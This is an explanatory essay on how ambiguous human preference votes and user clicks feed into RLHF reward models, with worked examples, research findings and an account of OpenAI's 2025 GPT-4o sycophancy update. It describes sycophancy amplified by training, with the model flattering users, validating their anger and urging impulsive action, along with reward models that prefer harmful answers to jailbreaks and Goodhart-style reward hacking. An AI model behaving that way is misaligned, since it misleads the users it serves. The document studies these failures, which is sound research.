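| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

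When a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust, scalable server, and another displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both follow a reasonable reading of the request, so raters could prefer different ones without disagreeing about quality.

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about factors to consider, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Which response a rater prefers will depend on whether they value thoroughness or want a quick answer. Raters can also disagree about style when they share a criterion. For example, two people can both judge recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" by the quality of the verse and still prefer different ones.

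Disputes about values mostly concern refusals. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other suggested some methods. In a case closer to the fence letter, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other said the user's assumption was wrong. Zhang and colleagues classify this under different kinds of refusal, and their list has no separate category for accepting a question's framing.

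Raters sometimes disagree because one of them makes an error. One response to a number theory question about finding a generator of a group recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who didn't notice that the method was wrong made a mistake, but one who noticed and still preferred the response for its explanation was weighing clarity against correctness. Raters can also misapply their instructions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes people who had a written definition of harm but flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the definition's rules.

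A disagreement between two raters over the fence letter could fall into any of the four groups. One rater might think the user wants help with a neighbour, while the other thinks the user wants a letter. One might judge the prose and the other the legal claim. They might disagree about whether a chatbot should repeat an unchecked accusation, or one of them might have missed the threat of a lawsuit in the last line.

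Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements. But they inferred the causes from the text, without asking the raters, and a difference in length is easy to see even when it didn't decide the vote. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked seven raters to choose between the responses in 23 pairs, then compare them on two or three attributes. The lowest agreement on any pair was 0.40 for overall preference and 0.58 for attributes. That fits raters who see the same features but weigh them differently. However, the researchers mostly picked pairs on which language models disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common this kind of disagreement is.

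### How reward models score disputed pairs

When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model could reflect this by giving them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training several reward models from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scoring 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For the model trained to predict HelpSteer2's pooled helpfulness scores, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority and 1.22 when raters disagreed. The gap was 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, which is closer to the gap for unopposed majorities than to the 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

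Training on every rater's scores instead of the pooled ones didn't solve this. It shrank the gaps generally, from 1.57 to 0.68 for undisputed preferences, but a small gap still didn't predict which pairs raters would dispute, scoring 0.48 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a spread of scores for each response, which reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The text therefore gives some indication of which pairs raters will dispute. This is evidence against inattention as the only cause of disagreement, because inattention should affect all pairs alike, although raters may also make more mistakes when two responses are close.

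Language models used in place of human raters are just as decisive. A judge using Arena's instructions picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73.1% of the undisputed ones. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified requests, it scored answers that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.94. Response A to the fence request might well score lower too, because it suggests measuring first.

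Later work has mostly tried to preserve or predict disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes Nvidia's release of HelpSteer2's individual votes and argues that differing preferences reflect human variety, but admits that they are hard to tell from errors in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models superficial cues such as formatting. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers were markedly worse at predicting disagreement where people varied most.

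### When both answers are acceptable

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one might choose 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that pooling votes into one winner hides other answers that people would accept.

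The researchers wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work, and collected three chatbot responses to each. Twenty Malaysian participants took part, with three judging each prompt's responses as acceptable or not and giving reasons. For 85 of the 107 prompts in the final data (79%), a majority accepted more than one response. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three people accepted a response giving practical advice about local culture, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. If only the most popular response counts, the explanation looks like a failure even though most of the raters accepted it.

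Choosing a single winner for each prompt also changed which responses looked popular. Responses labelled A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14, but a majority of raters accepted A for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73. Some of A's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule, since 41% of prompts had no single most accepted response.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues point out that people who accepted more responses weren't choosing less popular ones, but random acceptance would produce that result too. The written reasons are better evidence that participants thought about what they accepted. However, the instructions may have encouraged them to accept more by saying that there was no single correct answer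 and that they could accept as many responses as they liked.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and pooling votes wouldn't necessarily make one discard the runner-up. If half the raters choose 1957 and half choose 1963, the two answers get similar scores. But when raters have to pick one, their votes don't show whether they would accept either answer, think the other one is wrong, or dislike both.

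### One person, several judgments

The research company Prolific collects several judgments from each person in its HUMAINE project. Participants talk to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety, then pick an overall winner. They can declare a tie on any question. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe the method and an earlier round of data. The analysis of how the separate ratings relate to the overall pick comes from the company's own report on its own data, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. It sorts 48,864 votes that named an overall winner into three patterns:

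| Pattern | Share of votes | Separate ratings | Willingness to use the winner again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | All favoured the winner, with at most one tie | 4.52 |
| Focus | 41% | Some favoured the winner and the rest were ties | 4.40 |
| Flip | 17% | At least one favoured the loser | 4.27 |

In roughly one vote in six, the rater would have picked the other model if Prolific had asked about only one of the four qualities. These flips are the clearest sign that the criterion matters. Flips on trust happened most often in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

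A person can also cast a focus vote based on style alone or accuracy alone, but some ties in these votes may mean that the question didn't apply. Petrova and colleagues found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. They suggest that ordinary conversations don't consistently bring out these qualities.

A sweep may mean that one model was better in every way, but Prolific suspects a halo effect because a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five ratings. If so, the ratings miss some conflicts between criteria, and the 17% figure is too low.

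The 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons also repeated a given pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even across different topics and models. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. The repetition suggests stable personal criteria, but a habit of filling in forms a certain way, such as calling most things a tie, would also produce it.

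Prolific also tried to predict the winner from the conversation and never got much above 66% accuracy. In one attempt, a language model explained choices it had already seen, and the researchers turned its explanations into features such as naming sources or committing to a recommendation. They then had the conversations scored for those features without revealing the winner. Using the scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing, so some caution is also warranted about Zhang and colleagues' causes, which people assigned in hindsight too.

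### The case that many raters have no opinion

Raters may often disagree for no underlying reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a preference at all. They start from a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey respondents without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and paid raters have even more reason to give a rating.

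Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to imagine an opinion that would explain all three scores. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer struck the rater as balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, the rater had reasons for both scores but used a different criterion each time.

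These examples don't show how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored very similar prompts, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response, and only 44 also involved the same model. The differences in the other 92 may be reasonable. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 to people having no opinion and 14 to people forming one on the spot. Most of the remaining five look like confusion about the task.

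Their best-known figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so "inconsistent" has a special meaning here. For each rater and theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated:

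inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for one theme vary as much as their scores for a random mixture of requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a stalker's request 90 looks inconsistent, while someone who scores every privacy question 80 looks reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and they treat this as bias from unstable judgments. The gap could also arise because some people judge the topic and others judge the particular request.

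To measure the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view on whether its harm score was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If that figure is the two counts combined, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. They also leave open whether removing those raters would improve a reward model.

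A separate comparison also supports their argument. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, people's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a reworded version 0. But in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions changed ten raters' judgments little, with a kappa of about 0.80.

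### Asking the same rater again

If 100 raters split evenly between responses A and B, half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or all 100 may have tossed a coin. The votes look the same in both cases. A second round would distinguish them, because raters with firm preferences would all repeat their choices, while only about half of the coin-tossers would.

The same test works for less extreme cases. Suppose every rater has the same probability, p, of choosing B on any occasion. Then the chance that two different raters agree is

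p² + (1 − p)²

and the chance that one rater gives the same answer twice is exactly the same. With p = 0.8, both are 68%. So if disagreement is only noise, people should agree with themselves no more often than they agree with each other. The more their agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with others, the more the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides half of this test. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same response 68% of the time. They did so more often when they had first called it much better (73.9%) than slightly better (58.6%). Some of the changes were probably moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, a single "slightly better" vote is poor evidence of a settled preference. The participants judged responses to their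 own past queries, so there are no other raters' votes on the same pairs for comparison.

People may answer narrower questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they scored a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. But different raters agreed less about overall similarity and meaning than about form. Different criteria would produce this combination of stable individual scores and disagreement between people, although judging similarity isn't the same as choosing a favourite. Prolific plans to repeat comparisons with the same people to find out what causes its 66% limit, but hadn't done so when it published its report.

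Repeating a question can't show why raters consistently disagree. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass a consistency check. A changed answer also doesn't prove that a rater had no opinion, as the Kanye West example shows. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would also need to repeat some questions about specific criteria.

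For the fence letter, they could ask raters which response is better, which is better written, and which makes a claim that might be false, then repeat the questions a few weeks later. A rater who changes the overall choice but not the other two answers has probably started judging by a different criterion. Two raters who agree on both specific questions but still choose different responses are weighing writing and accuracy differently, or disagree about whether a chatbot should challenge the accusation. If a rater switches from B to A after someone points out the threat of a lawsuit, the rater probably missed it the first time.

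## What does a reward model learn when one click carries several meanings?

Companies seldom ask those follow-up questions. They usually have one vote per rater and no record of the reason, so a single score has to fit all the votes. The fence request shows roughly how much this matters. The percentages below are made up, but the same steps work with any others.

### Pooling two criteria

Suppose some raters judge by quality, meaning how well a response would serve the user, including whether its claims are sound. Of these raters, 80% choose response A, which warns that the fence may be legal. Other raters judge by whether they agree with the response. They side with the user against the neighbour, so only 10% of them choose A.

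If engineers trained a reward model on the quality votes alone, A would score ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points above B. With only the agreement votes, B would lead by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now pool the votes, with 60% of raters judging quality and 40% clicking on agreement. A's share is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

and its lead shrinks to ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. A gap that small normally means that raters find two responses about equally good, but here each group has a clear favourite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whom such scores describe a "mythical user".

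The order can also flip. If a share q of raters click based on agreement, A gets 0.8 − 0.7q of the votes, so B moves ahead when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. That would take three more agreement clickers in every hundred raters.

Pooling the two groups' votes favours A, but averaging their scores gives B a narrow lead (0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 2.20 = −0.05). The two methods disagree because vote shares change little when an already strong preference gets stronger. If the agreement clickers' support for A fell from 10% to 1%, their score gap would more than double, but A's share of the pooled vote would drop by less than four points. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that standard training ignores this difference. It treats the average of many people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of one average person,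 which is roughly right only when people's preferences are similar.

### Which users vote

Users of a product choose whether to vote, and what they judge by may affect that choice. Suppose a chatbot shows two responses and lets users pick one or ignore the question. Suppose also that 80% of users judge the responses by quality and vote 1% of the time, while the other 20% pick the one they agree with and vote 4% of the time.

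Among 100,000 users, 800 quality judges vote, and 640 of them choose A. 800 agreement clickers also vote, and 80 of them choose A. A gets 720 of the 1,600 votes, or 45%, and loses. If everyone had voted, A would have won with 66%. The agreement clickers are only a fifth of the users, but they reversed the result because they voted four times as often as the quality judges. If they had voted three times as often, the result would have been a tie.

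An analyst who knew each voter's group could correct this by counting every quality vote 100 times and every agreement vote 25 times, which brings A back to 66%. But the log doesn't record the group. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a correction based on the topic of the conversation, which a log does contain. It estimates response quality on each topic, then weights the topics by how often users raise them instead of by how often they leave feedback. In its basic form, the method assumes that the people who vote on a topic are representative of everyone who raises it. Our two groups ask about the same fence, so weighting by topic would leave A at 45%.

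When users rate single responses with thumbs or hearts, some responses also get more clicks than others from equally satisfied users. Suppose response A satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users click. Response B satisfies only 50%, but it is a finished letter, and people like to say thanks for those, so 4% of its satisfied users click. A then gets a click 0.8% of the time and B 2% of the time. A classifier that counts every missing click as a zero, like the one Han and colleagues built, would score B about 0.9 points higher even though it satisfied fewer people.

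*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same two difficulties in data such as whether a user copied a response. A satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything, and some responses are more likely than others to prompt copying. Existing corrections for one difficulty tend to rely on the other being absent.

### How much people care

A vote also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the rater. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer to get the reminder about fence heights, so they value A at 1 and B at 0.9. The other 40% have already measured the fence and read the council's rules, so they value A at 0 and B at 1.

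If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins with 60% of the vote. But A's average value is 0.6, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, because A is worth only 0.1 more than B to the majority and 1 less to the minority.

No way of counting the votes would fix this. In a different population, 60% might value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The votes again split 60 to 40, but now A has the higher average, 0.96 to 0.4. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons. They illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme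 for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the few users who need it.

Careless voting can make this better, oddly enough. If people often choose at random when they barely care, the proportion of votes carries some information about strength. Suppose a user picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

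where k measures how closely votes follow values. With k = 5, users who value A at 1 and B at 0.9 choose A only 62% of the time. Those who value A at 0 almost never choose it, so A gets 38% of the votes and B rightly wins. With k = 20, the first kind of user chooses A 88% of the time, and A wins again with 53%.

Gölz and colleagues work out how bad the loss can get under this kind of voting. They compare the best average value that a chatbot could achieve with the average value it achieves after training on votes. If each user casts one vote, then for any training method there is some population in which the best value is at least

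(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

times as high as the achieved value. For k = 5 that is 2.5, so the chatbot would deliver about 40% of what was possible. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad when k is large. It can grow exponentially with k when training has to keep the chatbot close to the original model, as it usually does. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they say little about the typical loss.

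The strength of a preference matters between prompts as well as between people. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The votes are about the same in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally important. That matters because training improves some responses at the expense of others. In one of their training runs, the model's fit to the raters' choices improved overall but worsened on 27 of the 100 test examples they tracked.

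They asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Raters said this took only 6–10% longer than ordinary voting. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes. This isn't surprising, since the first model was trained on the same kind of data used in the test, but it does show that the amounts weren't just noise. We still can't tell from the amounts what a rater was judging, since someone who is furious with the neighbour might pay a lot for letter B.

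### The hidden-context theorem

With three or more responses, rather than the two considered so far, pooled votes can rank B above A even when most raters prefer A to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of response a in hidden context z. The hidden context behind a vote can be the rater's criterion, income or identity, or the rater's state at the time, which is the subject of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Siththaranjan and colleagues define p(a, b) as the share of contexts in which a has a higher value than b, counting ties as half. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all the responses b that a might face. It is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat.

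According to the theorem, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda counts if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally common, and the reward model can give each response any score.

The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, the wins the formula predicts for each response against all its rivals must add up to the response's total wins in the data. Otherwise, a higher or lower score would fit better. Since a higher score always predicts more wins, the response that won more often overall must have the higher score. The predictions for individual pairs don't have to match the data.

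To see what this allows, add response C to the fence request. C is a rambling letter that makes the same accusation as B. Suppose 60% of raters judge quality and rank the responses A, B, C, while 40% click on agreement and rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their ranking:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
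| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that raters would choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% did. A would have scored higher than B if C had not been in the data.

The quality judges could make A rank first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. A click may therefore also mean that a rater chose a response they think is worse in order to influence the model.

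A company may not notice that its choice of responses to compare affects the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters, where raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also looked for the problem in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses and political groups as the kinds of rater. For 306 of the questions (20%), some change in how often each option appeared would alter the ranking, and for 136 of those it would change the top answer. The groups' preferences came from real surveys, but the comparisons were simulated, so 20% isn't an estimate for chatbot data.

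Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real votes with Anthropic's public dataset, where raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without telling the combined model which instruction applied. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

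| Votes used for training | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about which response is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. The two criteria don't conflict much on most prompts, but jailbreaks are written to make them conflict. An overall accuracy score would hardly reveal the problem.

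It isn't clear what the combined score should be. If raters differ in taste, the average value to all of them is a sensible goal, and Gölz and Shirali both use it to measure how far training falls short. But when some raters are judging the advice and others are taking the user's side, an average of their ratings doesn't measure what either group meant. The company would first have to decide how much each criterion should count.

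### What optimisation does to the score

Training the chatbot turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. Training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original chatbot was equally likely to give response A or B, this is how often it would give A after training:

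| Where the votes came from | A's share of votes | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality judges only | 80% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Pooled, 60% quality and 40% agreement | 52% | 52% | 60% | 83% |
| Optional vote, half from each group | 45% | 45% | 27% | 2% |

With the optional vote, B's 55% share of the votes becomes 98% of the chatbot's responses. If the company instead generates several candidates and keeps the best-scoring one, B wins every time both are available, regardless of the size of the gap.

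Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a chatbot is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower limit on training time is proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the scores. Narrowing the gap between two scores from 1.39 to 0.08 cuts the variance by a factor of about 300, which raises the limit almost sevenfold. Rescaling the scores, as engineers commonly do, could undo this if pooling shrank every gap equally. But gaps shrink most on prompts where the criteria conflict, so training will mainly affect responses to the other prompts.

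Shapira and colleagues' main result is that training makes a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the original chatbot's responses. Here r is the reward model's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. When β is small, agreement increases if responses that agree with the false belief score higher on average than those that correct it. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase agreement, even if corrections score higher on average. If the original chatbot almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is little for training to amplify.

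They also trace the scores back to the votes. Only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them can create the gap in scores, so a company could check for this bias by examining only those pairs.

To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring response from a larger set of candidates led to more agreement, while on the rest it led to less. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or disagree, so the responses may not be typical of what a chatbot would write. The experiment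 also doesn't show whether the original raters favored agreement or tried to judge accuracy and got it wrong.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. If they're right, the stronger bias would affect nearly all thumbs from chatbot users. It would also affect Anthropic's early crowdworkers more than OpenAI's contractors, who mostly judged responses to other people's prompts.

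### How much quality an extra point buys

A chatbot has far more than two possible responses, and most of them are neither pure flattery nor pure correction. A simple model covers this case. Let the score of a response be

score = quality + w × agreeableness

where quality and agreeableness each follow a standard normal distribution across the chatbot's responses, with correlation c. The weight w depends on how many of the clicks reflected agreement, and how strongly. If we pick a response with a given score, its expected quality is that score multiplied by

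(1 + wc) / (1 + w² + 2wc)

This formula is the ordinary regression of quality on score, with their covariance in the numerator and the variance of the score in the denominator. The table gives results for three choices of w and c, including the average quality of the highest-scoring response out of 16. If the score measured quality perfectly, that response would average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean quality.

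| w | c | Quality gained per point of score | Agreeableness gained per point | Average quality of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.07 | 0.36 | −0.33 |

When agreement counts as much as quality in the score and the two are unrelated, half of each extra point comes from better quality and half from more agreement. When agreement counts twice as much as quality and tends to go with lower quality, training raises the score without improving quality. If agreement counts three times as much, training makes the responses worse.

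Quality falls only if wc is below −1, so agreement must have a large weight and conflict with quality. If the correlation were −0.2, the weight would need to exceed 5. A conflict strong enough to lower quality is unlikely across all of a chatbot's conversations, since most questions contain no mistake to agree with. It's more plausible on requests like the fence letter, where the agreeable response repeats a claim that may be false. Training could therefore improve a chatbot on average while making it worse on those requests.

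In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same coefficient for a score that training pushes ever higher. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error in the score. That isn't true of the three examples in the table, but the regression formula doesn't need that assumption. They also find that the correlation between score and goal fades among the highest-scoring responses, even when the goal is still improving. A company that checked only its top responses might wrongly think the score had stopped working.

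Assuming that errors are normally distributed makes optimisation look safer than it may be, because very extreme errors are then very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. If large errors are much more common than exceptionally good responses, the highest scores come mostly from error. Further optimisation is then useless, or harmful if the errors tend to occur on bad responses. Nobody has measured how extreme the errors caused by ambiguous clicks are.

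*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the danger. A chatbot gives one of three responses, and its score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature:

| Response | How often the chatbot gives it | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

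Before training, the score looks excellent because its correlation with quality is about 0.88, but the worst response, response 3, has the highest score. A test on ordinary responses would not have revealed this. If the company generates four candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep response 3 only 8% of the time. With 100 candidates, this rises to 87%. As training favours response 3 more and more, average quality falls from 0.74 towards 0.4.

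### When more clicks help

Ambiguity doesn't harm the ranking if the criteria produce the same ranking of responses. If 60% of the agreement clickers had chosen A instead of 10%, A would get 72% of the votes at the original 60/40 mix, and no other mix could put B ahead. With more than two responses, if everyone ranks A above B, whatever their criterion, then A beats every other response at least as often as B does, so A has a higher Borda count.

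Random errors are harmless for a different reason. They move the result towards a tie but can't reverse it. If the 40% of raters who clicked to show agreement had tossed a coin instead, A would have 68% of the votes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). Because they clicked to show agreement, A got only 52%, and a few more raters like them would have reversed the result.

More votes of the same kind reduce random error, but they also make a consistent bias more likely to decide the result. In the optional vote, A's true share was 45%. With 100 votes, A would still win a majority by chance about 13% of the time, but with 10,000 it would almost never win one.

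More votes wouldn't remove a bias towards familiar wording either. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that raters systematically favour familiar text, and argues that this is a major reason chatbots' responses become less varied after training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model could estimate raters' preferences perfectly and still have this bias, because the bias is part of those preferences. The reward model may even exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's when only one feature of a response changes, and concludes that standard training can magnify small quirks in the data.

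A stable overall result doesn't prove that the ambiguity is harmless either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the preferences of different pools of raters, such as crowdworkers and screened experts, on the same pairs of responses. The preferred response changed for 29.8% of the pairs, but the ranking of six chatbots stayed the same. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so it could learn reversals that don't show up in a ranking of only a few chatbots.

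Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes, however many, can't reveal the average value of each response across different types of rater. But it helps to know which votes came from the same person, even if each person votes only twice. Suppose people judge two requests like the fence letter, and each uses the same criterion both times. With the original 60/40 mix, the chance that someone picks the cautious response both times is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 39%. If every rater were undecided and picked it 52% of the time, the chance would be 0.52² = 27%. The company could use this difference to tell a divided group from an undecided one, as it could by repeating a question. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of votes to estimate how much raters differ and partly correct the training.

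You couldn't tell from the pairs which group was judging quality, though. People may also switch criteria between votes, which Ghafouri and colleagues expect when a response has both strengths and weaknesses.

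## What happened when companies trained on users' reactions?

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on users' clicks and published accounts of the problems that followed. OpenAI's case is better known, but Meta's two papers contain more evidence about what the clicks meant.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it was lavishing praise on them. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on 27 April, OpenAI tried to curb the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

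The problem was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

That was the second of two explanations. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days earlier and says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second explains how the feedback entered the training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for things such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each reward shapes how the model behaves. In the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

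The update combined several changes, including training on the thumbs, changes to the chatbot's memory of users, and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

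Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model flatter users. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering response, and three changes each add the equivalent of 0.4 points to it. The plainer response still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but the flattering one leads by 0.2 with all three. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them, so a problem like this would appear only in the combined model.

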